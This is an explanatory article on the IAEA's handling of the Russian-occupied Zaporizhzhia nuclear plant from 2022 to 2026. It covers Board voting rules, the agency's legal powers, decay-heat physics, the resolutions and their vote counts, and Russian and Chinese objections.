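# The IAEA and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant: the Board of Governors, the Director General and Russia, 2022 to 2026

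## The agency, the plant and its seizure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that verifies that nuclear material is used peacefully and promotes nuclear power and nuclear safety. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant (ZNPP), at Enerhodar in south-eastern Ukraine, has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Russian forces captured the plant in March 2022, in the second week of the full-scale invasion, and Russia has held it since.

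Russia also has a seat on the agency's Board of Governors, the 35-state body that makes its policy. The Board has condemned Russia's conduct several times and demanded that Russia give the plant back. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General since 2019, has kept a small team at the plant since September 2022, which requires Moscow's agreement. Governments disagree about what the condemnations and the mission have each achieved, and whether one hinders the other.

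### Who decides in Vienna

Under the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, all member states meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference approves the budget and the appointment of the Director General, elects most of the Board, and can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds majority. Otherwise it mostly makes recommendations. The Board runs the agency's affairs between Conference meetings.

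Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten IAEA members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" to serve on the next Board, along with the most advanced member in any of the eight world regions that the ten don't cover. In practice the regional rule adds three states, for a total of 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, by regional quota, and an elected state has to sit out the following term before it can stand again. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can and does designate the same states again every year.

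Russia owes its seat to this arrangement. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, lists the Soviet Union among the first five states designated as most advanced in 1957. By the end of the 1960s the United States was describing the designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members", and Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists Russia among the designated members for 2025–26, alongside the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom.

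The Board designates members by their rank in nuclear technology, and the Statute sets no test of conduct. A majority that wanted Russia off the Board would have to find that ten other countries are ahead of it in nuclear technology. Even then, the regional rule would bring Russia back unless the majority also found a more advanced country in Eastern Europe. Nobody has seriously tried to remove Russia this way. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported in *Russia to continue as IAEA Board of Governors member next year* that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, called the designation for 2024–25 a unanimous decision from which Ukraine had "predictably" distanced itself. When the Board made its designations for 2026–27, the European Union accepted in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) that the decision had a basis in the Statute, but called it unacceptable that a designated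 member continued to violate another member state's sovereignty.

Enlarging the Board would not change this either. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would raise the total to 43 seats, 18 of them designated, but two-thirds of member states must accept it before it takes effect. By Mayhew's count, 68 states had accepted it by 2025 and 120 were needed. Moscow has long regarded the Board as tilted against it. In 1961 Soviet delegates objected to an "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies, and argued for dividing the seats equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries.

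No state has a veto. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, each Governor has one vote and a simple majority of those present and voting settles most questions. The budget, the choice of a Director General and a few procedural matters, such as reopening a vote within four months, need a two-thirds majority. A tied proposal fails. Abstentions do not count as votes, so with all 35 Governors present, a resolution could pass by eight votes to seven with twenty abstaining. A government that dislikes a text but does not want to defend Russia can therefore abstain without blocking it, since defeating it requires enough governments to vote no.

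In the UN Security Council, by contrast, Russia can veto resolutions. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, while the Board cannot make an army leave a power station. The Statute directs the agency to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, but Russia can veto any action proposed there.

The Director General, Rafael Grossi, heads the Secretariat, the agency's international staff. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and the IAEA's Statute places him "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. He appoints and organises the staff. Neither he nor the staff may take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and every member state undertakes not to try to influence them. The Board can therefore direct him, but no single member state, such as Russia, Ukraine or the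 United States, can. He has no vote in the Board, but he can ask it to meet and must urgently alert it to facts that may require it to act.

The Statute does not specify how far a Director General may go in negotiating with a government the Board has condemned. The Board's 2022 resolutions asked Grossi to monitor and report on the situation in Ukraine, and left the diplomacy this required largely to him.

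### What the agency can require

The agency's safeguards work and its safety work at the ZNPP have very different legal bases, and much of the confusion about its powers there comes from treating them as one.

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency and accept its inspections, as Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) sets out. Ukraine's agreement has been in force since 22 January 1998, according to the IAEA's treaty register. Inspectors verify the fuel at the ZNPP under that agreement with Ukraine, even though Russian forces now control access to the plant.

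Nuclear safety means preventing accidents, and nuclear security means preventing theft, sabotage and attack. The agency's role in both is mainly advisory. It publishes more than 200 safety standards, according to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR. Countries use them in different ways. Britain, for example, has compared its own assessment principles with them. The standards bind the agency in its own activities and states in operations that the agency assists. Otherwise, according to the *IAEA Safety Standards overview* (2024), member states are free to adopt them or not. The standards cover only peaceful facilities, and their drafters did not have a plant on a front line in mind.

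The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* describes the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, as the first legally binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations. Parties to the Convention submit national reports and review each other's, but the Convention does not give IAEA inspectors a right of entry.

At the ZNPP, the agency can therefore insist on counting fuel but not on seeing a diesel generator or a control room. Its safety experts are there because Ukraine asked for help and Russia lets them in, and how much they see depends on the people running the site. In his February 2024 report to the Board, *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (IAEA, 2024), Grossi wrote that the team still did not have "timely and appropriate access" to every area that mattered for safety and security.

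### The plant and its capture

The ZNPP stands on the southern bank of the Dnipro, beside the former Kakhovka reservoir, which emptied after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in June 2023. Ukraine holds Nikopol, the town on the opposite bank. The river has been the front line along this stretch since 2022, so the plant lies within artillery range of both armies, and its power lines cross a war zone. Each of the six reactors is a Soviet-designed pressurised-water unit that turns about 3,000 megawatts of heat into about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Before the war, the reactors supplied roughly a fifth of Ukraine's electricity.

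Russian troops took the site in the early hours of 4 March 2022, the day after the Board adopted its first resolution on the invasion. The fighting set fire to a training building near the reactors, but no radioactive material escaped. Ukrainian staff kept operating the plant under Russian military control, and specialists from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, soon joined them. Some of the reactors still fed electricity to the Ukrainian grid that summer. The last working reactor stopped generating on 11 September 2022, ten days after the agency established its continuous presence at the plant.

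On 5 October 2022 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that declared the plant Russian federal property and ordered the creation of a state company to run it. A week later the UN General Assembly declared that the "attempted illegal annexation" of four Ukrainian regions, including the one where the plant stands, had no validity under international law. In November the Board refused to recognise Russia's attempt to take ownership of the plant. Russia's nuclear regulator has issued licences for the plant, but Ukraine's regulator, the State Nuclear Regulatory Inspectorate (SNRIU), still treats the licence it issued to Energoatom, the Ukrainian state operator, as the valid one.

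The chain reaction has stopped in a reactor in either hot or cold shutdown. In cold shutdown the water around the fuel is below boiling point, while in hot shutdown the operators keep it hot and under pressure so that the unit can raise steam. The plant used that steam to treat liquid waste and to heat Enerhodar, where many of its workers live. On 8 June 2023 SNRIU ordered all six units into cold shutdown, but according to the IAEA, Units 4 and 5 were still in hot shutdown in mid-November. Unit 5 was moved to cold shutdown on 22 November, after staff found boron in a part of its cooling system where there should have been none. The following month the plant installed four diesel-fired steam generators. The agency judged that these could treat all the liquid waste and that no unit needed to stay in hot shutdown any longer, but it could not get the plant to confirm that it would end the practice.

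Unit 4 eventually went into cold shutdown too. 李 (2026) reported for China's state news agency Xinhua, in *国际原子能机构：扎波罗热核电站安全风险持续存在*, that all six units have been in cold shutdown since 2024. The plant no longer produces electricity but still consumes some. On 26 November 2026 both of its external power lines were down, for the 28th time in the war by the IAEA's count, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026).

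### Why a shut-down plant needs electricity

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments are radioactive, and as they decay they keep giving off heat after the splitting has stopped. This decay heat cannot be switched off, so water has to carry it away. That takes electricity to run the pumps that circulate water through the core and the pumps that cool that water. Since the reservoir drained, the plant has depended on groundwater wells, whose pumps also need power.

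Spent fuel also needs cooling. After operators remove it from a reactor, they keep it for years in a deep pool of water, which must itself be cooled and topped up. Only the oldest fuel at the ZNPP sits in dry casks, where the surrounding air cools it.

All of this normally runs on electricity from the outside grid (off-site power). If the grid connection fails, emergency diesel generators start. They can run for as long as they have fuel and nothing breaks. At an occupied plant on a front line, that depends on tanker lorries, spare parts and mechanics. If the generators fail too, the water begins to warm.

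How fast it warms depends on how long the reactor has been off. A standard approximation for decay heat is

P/P₀ = 0.066 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

where P₀ is the reactor's thermal power while it was running, T is how long it ran and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. Take a core of 3,000 megawatts that ran for one year, so that T is about 31.5 million seconds. An hour after shutdown t is 3,600. The first term in the bracket comes to 0.194 and the second to 0.032, and multiplying the difference by 0.066 gives 0.0107, or about 1 per cent of full power. That is 32 megawatts. Four years after shutdown t is about 126 million seconds and the two terms have almost converged, at 0.0240 and 0.0229. The same sum then gives roughly 0.2 megawatts. The last column below shows how much water the heat would boil away if nothing else removed it.

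| Time since shutdown | Decay heat (MW) | Share of full power | Water boiled away per hour (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32 | 1.1% | 51 |
| 1 day | 14 | 0.5% | 23 |
| 30 days | 4.2 | 0.14% | 6.6 |
| 1 year | 0.8 | 0.03% | 1.3 |
| 4 years | 0.2 | 0.007% | 0.3 |

The formula is approximate. Its estimate is too low soon after shutdown, when textbooks usually put decay heat at about 1.5 per cent of full power after an hour, or 45 megawatts. Its estimate after several years is probably a little too high. Published values for spent fuel from pressurised-water reactors are near 2 kilowatts per tonne of uranium after five years, or about 0.14 megawatts for a core of this type, which holds some 70 tonnes. By both the formula and the published values, a core four years after shutdown gives off less than a hundredth of the heat it gave off in the first hour.

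This changes the timescale of a blackout from minutes to days. Suppose that 100 tonnes of water at 40 °C surround the fuel, every pump stops and no heat escapes. At 32 megawatts, the water starts to boil after 13 minutes, and half of it is gone within about 70 minutes. At 0.2 megawatts, it starts to boil after a day and a half, and half of it is gone in nearly eight days. The real margin at the ZNPP should be longer, because the pipework holds more water than this and the walls of the system shed some of the heat. An outage of a few hours therefore does not bring these reactors close to melting. The danger is a long outage in which the power lines stay down, the diesel generators give out and nobody can bring in water or fuel.

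The margin exists because the reactors have been off for so long. If Russia restarted one and ran it for a year, the top row of the table would apply to that unit again the next time it shut down.

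## The case for condemning Russia and demanding withdrawal

Ukraine and the governments that vote with it in Vienna argue that the occupation causes the danger at the ZNPP. They say that inspections, spare parts and repaired power lines deal only with the consequences, and that the plant will be safe again when Russia leaves and the licensed Ukrainian operator takes it back. Between March 2022 and March 2026 the Board of Governors adopted seven resolutions on the war, and the General Conference has adopted one every September since 2023. The wording of these resolutions shows how much of Ukraine's argument other governments were willing to vote for.

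### Why Ukraine treats the occupation as the hazard

The argument begins with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which gives the licence holder prime responsibility for a plant's safety. The regulator that issued the licence inspects the plant and can order the operator to change how it runs. At the ZNPP, Energoatom holds the Ukrainian licence but cannot send its managers in, while the people who control the site answer to Moscow. In June 2023, for example, SNRIU, the Ukrainian regulator, ordered all six reactors into cold shutdown, but in mid-November two were still in hot shutdown.

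Ukraine's supporters also blame the occupation for the plant's other problems. In November 2022 the Board complained that Ukrainian operating staff were under pressure and in some cases detained. In March 2024 it listed too few qualified staff, gaps in maintenance, unreliable supply chains, vulnerable supplies of water and power, and anti-personnel mines replanted between the inner and outer fences. Most of this follows directly from a foreign army holding the site. Energoatom did not lay the mines or detain the staff. If the soldiers left, it could return to its own suppliers and recall some of the trained workers who have gone.

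The reasoning also does not depend on who fired a particular shell. In November 2022 the Board complained of power cuts "following shelling in the surrounding area", without saying who had fired. If the plant came under fire because Russia had made it part of the front, Russia is responsible for the danger whichever side fired. The European Union goes further and blames Russian fire directly. In a statement to the Board published by its diplomatic service, EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026), the EU said that Russia's "continued military attacks" gravely endangered nuclear safety. Eleven other countries joined the statement, including Norway, Georgia and Ukraine.

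The argument is weakest on electricity. Russian strikes have also hit substations that serve the three nuclear plants Ukraine still runs, so a plant can lose its off-site power without being occupied. And if Ukraine regained the ZNPP during the war, the plant would still be within artillery range of the front. Ukraine has responded by asking for more than a change of operator. At the General Conference in September 2025, its energy minister called the occupation "an act of nuclear piracy" and asked for an international control mechanism that would demilitarise the plant and return it to Ukraine, according to the Energy Ministry's *Svitlana Grynchuk* (2025).

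Although Russia ignores the resolutions, Ukrainian officials see them as a way of putting international pressure on Moscow, as Euromaidan Press reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board condemns Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid*. The resolutions also serve a legal purpose, because they contest Russia's claim to own the plant, and a claim that nobody contests for years can come to look settled. When the General Conference adopted its 2025 resolution, Ukraine's foreign ministry stressed that this was the third year in a row that the Conference had refused to recognise attempts to legitimise the occupation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian MFA welcomes adoption of IAEA resolution on nuclear safety* (2025).

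### The three resolutions of 2022

Poland and Canada, both Board members, asked for an emergency meeting on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began. They also submitted the draft resolution. The Board adopted it on 3 March by 26 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, as the Polish government reported on Gov.pl in *The IAEA Board of Governors in Vienna adopted a Resolution* (2022). Russia and China voted against.

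On 3 March, Russian troops held Chornobyl, the site of the 1986 accident, but had not yet taken the ZNPP, and the Board did not mention the plant by name. The Board's resolution, which the IAEA published as *The safety, security and safeguards implications of the situation in Ukraine* (2022), calls on Russia to cease "all actions against, and at" Chornobyl and any other Ukrainian nuclear facility, so that the Ukrainian authorities can "preserve or promptly regain full control" of their plants. Ukraine still controlled the ZNPP that day, but Russian troops entered the site the following night.

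The Board used restrained language, saying that it "deplores the Russian Federation's actions in Ukraine". In diplomatic usage, "deplore" is milder than "condemn", and "actions" is more neutral than "aggression". The Board did use "aggression" in a later paragraph, where it expressed grave concern that Russia's aggression was keeping safeguards inspectors from their work. The Polish government nonetheless told its public that the Board had deplored "Russian aggression against Ukraine". The UN General Assembly had been blunter the day before the Board acted, when it deplored the aggression "in the strongest terms".

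When the Board returned to the subject on 15 September, Russia had held the ZNPP for six months, and the IAEA Support and Assistance Mission to Zaporizhzhya (ISAMZ) had been there for two weeks. The Board adopted a second text under the same title (IAEA, 2022) by 26 votes to 2, with 7 abstentions. In it, the Board expressed grave concern that Russia "has not heeded the call" to stop. It named the ZNPP and deplored the "ongoing presence of Russian forces and Rosatom personnel" there as a direct threat to safety.

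The mention of Rosatom widened the complaint beyond the obvious hazard of soldiers and artillery to include nuclear professionals, whom Russia could present as a help. The Board majority classed them with the troops because they had no authority from Ukraine to be there. The demand hardly changed. The Board again called on Russia to cease all actions against and "at" the plant so that Ukraine could regain control. It did not yet explicitly tell Russia to leave, though the call could be read that way, since Russia could scarcely occupy the plant without acting there. The Board also supported ISAMZ and encouraged member states to send Ukraine the equipment it asked for.

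Putin's October 2022 decree declaring the plant Russian property brought the issue of ownership to the Board, which adopted a third resolution on 17 November by 24 votes to 2, with 7 abstentions. The IAEA's November text (2022) contains the first explicit demand for withdrawal, that Russia "immediately withdraw its military and other personnel" from the plant. "Other personnel" covers Rosatom's specialists, so Russia could not comply by withdrawing only its soldiers.

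The Board also refused to recognise the attempted annexation of the territory around the plant and called on Russia to give up its "baseless claims of ownership". It welcomed Grossi's confirmation that the agency recognised no change in the status of any part of Ukraine. It also addressed Russia's allegation that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", for which inspectors had found no evidence. Neither this text nor the September one lists the states that proposed it.

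The three resolutions of 2022 moved quickly from a call to stop attacking nuclear sites to a demand that Russia vacate one of them and drop its claim to own it. All three cite safeguards inspections as a reason why Ukraine should control its plants. Safeguards are plainly within the Board's competence, whatever a government thinks about the Board's right to pronounce on the war.

### Return under the Ukrainian licence

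The Board adopted its next resolution sixteen months later, on 7 March 2024, by 20 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions. This time Ukraine drafted the text, as Energoatom noted in *The IAEA Board of Governors has adopted a resolution demanding immediate return* (2024). The resolution's demands go further than those in any other Board resolution on the plant.

According to the text published by the IAEA, the Board called for the "urgent withdrawal of all unauthorized military and other unauthorized personnel" and for the plant's immediate return to the competent Ukrainian authorities, "consistent with the existing licence" issued by SNRIU. In 2022 the Board had referred only to Ukrainian control in general. By tying that control to a specific licence, it now recognised the authority of SNRIU over the plant rather than that of Russia's regulator, Rostekhnadzor, which had been issuing its own licences.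 Neither a Ukrainian operator working under a Russian licence nor a joint administration that sidelined SNRIU would meet the Board's terms.

The word "unauthorized" similarly made Ukrainian law the test of who could stay at the plant. Rosatom's engineers failed that test however competent they were, while the agency's own team could stay with Ukraine's consent.

The sponsors also used the resolution to attach a condition to Grossi's diplomacy. On 30 May 2023 he had presented the UN Security Council with five principles for protecting the plant. These forbid, among other things, attacks on or from the plant and its use as a base for heavy weapons. They do not require Russia to hand the plant back, so Russia could in principle observe all five and stay there. The Board stressed that any implementation of the principles must fully respect Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and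 asked Grossi to keep reporting on whether they were being observed. It also said that ISAMZ needed timely access to every area important for safety and security.

Ukraine's energy ministry also presented the vote as a defence of the IAEA. Bukvy's *IAEA approved resolution on the urgent return of the ZNPP* quotes the ministry as saying that Russia was openly hostile to the agency and was "deliberately" undermining confidence in the non-proliferation system. Under that system, a country without nuclear weapons submits its plants to inspection and expects in return to operate them in peace. Ukraine had accepted inspection, but Russia, a nuclear-armed member of the Board, had taken its largest plant by force.

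The March 2024 text is weaker than Ukrainian summaries tend to suggest. Energoatom wrote that it "demands" withdrawal and "requires" the plant's return, but the Board wrote "calls for". The paragraph calling for withdrawal also does not mention Russia, although the preceding paragraph does.

### A hospital, then the power grid

None of the three later resolutions is mainly about the occupation. On 8 July 2024 a missile hit Okhmatdyt, the national children's hospital in Kyiv, during a wave of strikes on several cities. The strikes killed at least 41 people and injured more than 170, according to *The situation in Ukraine and technical co-operation*, by Britain's ambassador to the agency (Kitsell, 2024). Ukraine, by then a member of the Board, asked for an extraordinary meeting, according to *Extraordinary meeting of the IAEA Board of Governors* (Italy's Permanent Representation in Vienna,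 2024).

The IAEA helps member states use radiation in medicine, and its technical cooperation programme had supported the diagnosis and treatment of children with cancer at Okhmatdyt hospital. In the resolution of 12 July, published by the IAEA (2024), the Board "condemns in the strongest terms the disruption of IAEA technical assistance" caused by Russia's strike. This was much stronger than the "deplores" of 2022, and the same sentence names Russia. But the sentence condemns the disruption of an aid programme, the part of the event that a nuclear agency could claim was within its remit. The Board passed the resolution by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to Reuters' *IAEA Board condemns attack on Kyiv children's hospital, blaming Russia* (2024).

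Ukraine convened the Board again on 12 December 2024, two weeks after a large Russian attack on the power system. Missiles and drones had hit substations that connect three Ukrainian nuclear plants to the grid. The Board adopted Ukraine's draft by 22 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions. In the key sentence, the Board states that attacks on infrastructure supplying nuclear plants with off-site power "represent a direct threat to nuclear safety and security", as quoted in Ukrinform's *IAEA Board of Governors condemns attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure*.

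For the first time, the resolution did not mention Russia. Ukraine avoided a direct mention to win broad support, including China's, according to Rikard Jozwiak, an editor at the broadcaster Radio Liberty, cited in UNN's *IAEA adopted a resolution submitted by Ukraine on security of energy infrastructure*. China voted against it anyway. Moscow was no more favourable, and the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Zakharova (2024), attributed the meeting to "the Kiev regime" and "the collective West" in *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's comment on the IAEA Board of Governors*.

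Omitting Russia's name looks like a poor trade. Ukraine did not need more votes to pass the resolution, since the March and July texts had both named Russia and passed by 20 to 2. It could gain a broader show of support, and it got two more votes than in July, from a Board whose membership had since changed. In return, it accepted a text that described attacks without identifying the attacker.

A better reason to shift the focus from the occupation of the ZNPP to the strikes on the grid was that an accident caused by the strikes could develop faster. The ZNPP's reactors had been off for more than two years, while the plants behind the damaged substations were still generating electricity. If the grid and the diesel generators failed at one of those plants, its operators would have far less time to restore cooling. Ukraine's supporters could also point to existing rules. Secure off-site power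 is the fourth of the "seven pillars", the conditions for nuclear safety and security in an armed conflict that Grossi listed in March 2022. Energoatom's *Shelling of Ukraine's energy infrastructure critical for the operation of domestic NPPs* (2024) described the attacks as a violation of that pillar.

Canada and the Netherlands submitted the seventh resolution, which the Board adopted on 5 March 2026 by 20 votes to 4, with 10 abstentions (AFP, *US opposes UN nuclear watchdog resolution on Ukraine power grid strikes*, 2026). The Board expressed concern at "repeated and intensified attacks" on the grid and repeated its December 2024 finding that such attacks directly threaten nuclear safety. It added that attacks on the ZNPP's power supply do so as well. Murphy's *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine's power grid* (2026) judged the wording weaker than that of earlier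 resolutions. The United States voted against for the first time, alongside Russia, China and Niger.

Ukrainian officials still took the resolution to be about Russia. Energoatom's *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution on risks* (2026) describes it as a resolution about the Russian Federation's attacks, and quotes the company's chief executive, Pavlo Kovtonyuk, as saying that "the enemy is deliberately attacking substations". Denys Shmyhal, the energy minister, was more interested in the Board's support for the agency's expert missions to those substations, which record the damage from each attack and assess how it affects the nuclear plants' power supply. In the Ukrainian Energy Ministry's *International Atomic Energy Agency Board of Governors Adopts Resolution on Nuclear Safety* (2026), he called their findings "facts needed both to prevent incidents and to ensure international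 accountability". A resolution can provide this practical benefit without naming anyone, because Energoatom or a prosecutor can use a damage report years later, when other evidence may show who launched the missile.

### What the vote counts can show

The table lists the seven votes. The last column shows which Board cast each one, because the General Conference replaces half of the 22 elected members every September.

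| Date | Main subject | For | Against | Abstained | Not voting | Share of the 35 seats in favour | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | Russian actions at nuclear sites | 26 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 74% | 2021–22 |
| 15 September 2022 | Russian presence at the ZNPP | 26 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 74% | 2021–22 |
| 17 November 2022 | Withdrawal from the ZNPP, ownership claim | 24 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 69% | 2022–23 |
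| 7 March 2024 | Return of the ZNPP under its Ukrainian licence | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 57% | 2023–24 |
| 12 July 2024 | Strike on the Okhmatdyt hospital | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 57% | 2023–24 |
| 12 December 2024 | Attacks on the power grid | 22 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 63% | 2024–25 |
| 5 March 2026 | Attacks on the power grid | 20 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 57% | 2025–26 |

Support fell from about three-quarters of the seats to well under two-thirds. But it stayed above half, so each resolution would have passed even if every abstaining and absent state had voted no.

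The number of votes in favour changed only when the Board's membership did, which suggests that the fall came from turnover rather than from governments tiring of the war or balking at stronger demands. Two of the Boards voted twice, and in each the number in favour stayed the same. The 2021–22 Board gave 26 votes to the mild text of March 2022 and 26 to the sharper one of September. The 2023–24 Board gave 20 votes to the most demanding resolution on the plant and, four months later, 20 to one about a children's hospital.

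Poland, one of the two original sponsors, was no longer on the Board in November 2022 because its term had just ended. Only one round of Board elections took place between the November 2022 vote and the March 2024 vote, when four fewer members voted yes. Eleven seats changed hands in that round, which could easily account for the whole drop, but the totals alone are not enough to prove that it did. One government may have switched from yes to abstention while another switched from abstention to yes, and the March 2024 text asked for more than its predecessor, which may have put off some of the new members.

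For the same reason, nobody can say whether leaving out Russia's name in December 2024 won Ukraine any votes. The total rose by two, but another Board election had taken place in September.

The March 2026 vote is different because at least one government changed its position. The United States, which had backed the earlier resolutions, voted no. Ukraine no longer had a vote. It was an elected member of the Board in July 2024, and because elected members cannot serve two terms in a row, it had to leave by September 2025. The loss of these two votes equals the whole fall from 22 to 20, although gains and losses among the other seats that changed hands may have cancelled out. Ukraine's departure probably also explains why Canada and the Netherlands submitted the text.

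### The General Conference and the UN General Assembly

All member states can vote in the General Conference, so its totals, unlike the Board's, are not affected by rotating membership. The Conference adopted its first resolution on the subject on 28 September 2023 and its second on 20 September 2024. In the second, it declared that Ukraine's nuclear plants, including the ZNPP, must operate "under full sovereign control of Ukraine", and called for the urgent withdrawal of unauthorised personnel from the ZNPP and the plant's immediate return to Ukraine. The vote was 65 to 8, with 43 abstentions. Fifty-two states co-sponsored the resolution, according to Ukrinform's report *IAEA*.

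The 2024 text also makes demands of Russia for as long as it occupies the plant. The Conference said that "until it returns" the plant, Russia should give ISAMZ unrestricted and timely access to all relevant locations and share information openly. The sponsors evidently saw no contradiction between this and demanding that Russia leave. The interim demand was more useful to the agency's staff than the demand for withdrawal, because they could cite it whenever the plant's management refused them entry to a turbine hall.

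The Conference repeated both demands in September 2025, by 62 votes to 7 with 46 abstentions. It also made the passage on safeguards more specific, asking that inspectors be able to carry out "physical verification activities at the ZNPP", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA urges Russia to withdraw from Zaporizhia*. Ukraine's foreign ministry called the result an absolute majority. It was a majority of the 115 states that took part (54 per cent), but about a third of the agency's roughly 180 members.

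In September 2026, 63 states voted for a resolution drafted by Canada and Ukraine. The Conference asked for the demilitarisation of the plant and the restoration of Ukrainian control, according to UNN's *Резолюцию по ядерной безопасности Украины поддержали 63 страны* (2026). Russia's foreign ministry replied that most delegations had either refused to support the text or not voted at all, and declared it legally void, as Kryukov (2026) reported in *В МИД назвали резолюцию Генконференции МАГАТЭ по Украине юридически ничтожной*. Moscow is right that most members did not vote for the resolution, since 63 is again about a third of the membership. But in 2024 and 2025 no more than eight states voted with Russia, and the others that did not vote in favour abstained or stayed away.

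Support in the Conference has hardly changed, with 65 votes, then 62, then 63, and the demand for the plant's return was as firm in 2026 as in 2024. Although the Board's texts have narrowed to the power grid, Ukraine's supporters still make the larger demand once a year in the Conference. They now use the Board mostly to respond to particular attacks.

The UN General Assembly has made the demand in the strongest form, using "demands" where the Board uses "calls for". Ukraine submitted the resolution with more than 50 co-sponsors, as Anadolu Agency reported in *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Ukraine's nuclear safety* (2024). The Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/316, *Safety and security of nuclear facilities of Ukraine* (2024), on 11 July 2024, the day before the Board's vote on the hospital, by 99 votes to 9 with 60 abstentions. It told Russia to end its aggression and withdraw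 all its forces from Ukraine unconditionally, and separately to remove its military and other unauthorised personnel from the ZNPP and return the plant at once, according to the summary in Energoatom's *On July 11, 2024, the UN General Assembly voted in favor* (2024). The demand for full withdrawal fills the gap in the narrower case for returning only the plant, which would leave it on a front line.

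The General Assembly votes also suggest that rotation alone does not explain the decline in support on the Board, because every UN member has a permanent vote in the Assembly. In October 2022, 143 states voted to reject Russia's attempted annexations. Less than two years later, only 99 voted for resolution 78/316. The two texts differ, and some governments may have objected to taking a nuclear safety question to the Assembly at all. But a fall of 44 votes is too large to confidently attribute to wording, and some of the governments that joined the Board after 2022 had probably become less willing to support such resolutions before taking their seats.

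## Russia's case as a Board member and as the accused

Board members can vote on resolutions about their own conduct, and Russia has voted against all seven on the war. Mikhail Ulyanov, its envoy in Vienna, argues that the agency has no authority to pronounce on armies and borders, and that the resolutions are political documents full of mistakes. Moscow also maintains that the ZNPP is now a Russian plant and that Ukraine is the side shelling it. China votes with Russia, but says it objects to the agency exceeding its authority and to the way sponsors push the resolutions through.

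### Whether the agency may tell an army to leave

Ulyanov made the argument about authority most fully at the General Conference on 20 September 2024. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2024), he accused the sponsors of trying to give the Conference the powers of the Security Council by having it decide on war and peace, sovereignty, territorial integrity and the withdrawal of troops. He said no provision of the Statute allowed this. He also warned that the same Western approach had left the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons "half destroyed". Russia had lost an election for its seat on that organisation's executive council in November 2023. It cannot lose its seat on the IAEA Board in the same way, because that seat is filled by designation.

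He had made the same complaint about the Board that March, saying that the 20 governments that voted for the plant's return to Ukraine "obviously went beyond the mandate of the board and the entire agency" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia*).

China has held this position since the first vote. In March 2022 its ambassador, Wang Qun, said that the Board had gone beyond the agency's mandate "by introducing many politicised elements", Ahram Online reported. At the 2024 Conference another Chinese delegate, Yue Ping, said that the sponsors had not consulted member states properly and had forced the text through by putting it to a vote, though it was Russia that had asked for the vote. Yue urged all parties to show restraint and said that only a political settlement would remove the danger. She did not accuse Ukraine of anything or defend Russia's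 presence at the plant.

The Statute partly supports the objection. It never mentions troops or occupation, and it requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". But it also lets the Conference discuss any matter within the Statute's scope and make recommendations to member states. Neither the Board nor the Conference has claimed the Security Council's power to compel a withdrawal, so Ulyanov's comparison is exaggerated.

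Control of a nuclear plant is plainly a nuclear matter where safeguards are concerned. Ukraine has to submit all its nuclear material to inspection, whereas Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, chooses which of its civil plants to offer. The agency therefore cannot say which rules apply to the fuel at the ZNPP without taking a view on whose plant it is. Control is also a nuclear matter for safety, because the licence holder is responsible for the plant and two regulators claim the right to license it.

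The Board has also been more cautious about territory than Ulyanov suggests. In November 2022 it refused to recognise Russia's claim to the plant, "consistent with" resolution ES-11/4, in which the UN General Assembly had already rejected the annexations. Grossi still quoted that passage in his September 2025 report (IAEA, 2025). The Board has told Russia to leave the plant, while the General Assembly has demanded that it leave Ukraine altogether.

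Canada, which introduced the 2024 text at the Conference, argued instead that it dealt with safety, security and safeguards. Its delegate cited Grossi's 250 updates and the permanent mission at the plant as proof that the text was linked to the agency's work. The updates and the mission show that the agency may work at the plant, but they do not show that it may ask soldiers to leave.

Earlier practice partly supports the sponsors. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq was building under agency safeguards. The Board condemned Israel within a week, before the Security Council did, and that September the General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel. In 2009 the Conference restated its view that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear site violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's own Statute. The agency has therefore long been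 willing to condemn a member for attacking a nuclear site. The demand for withdrawal goes further than the Osirak precedent, because Israel did not occupy the reactor and the Board did not have to decide whether it could tell an army to leave a plant it had captured.

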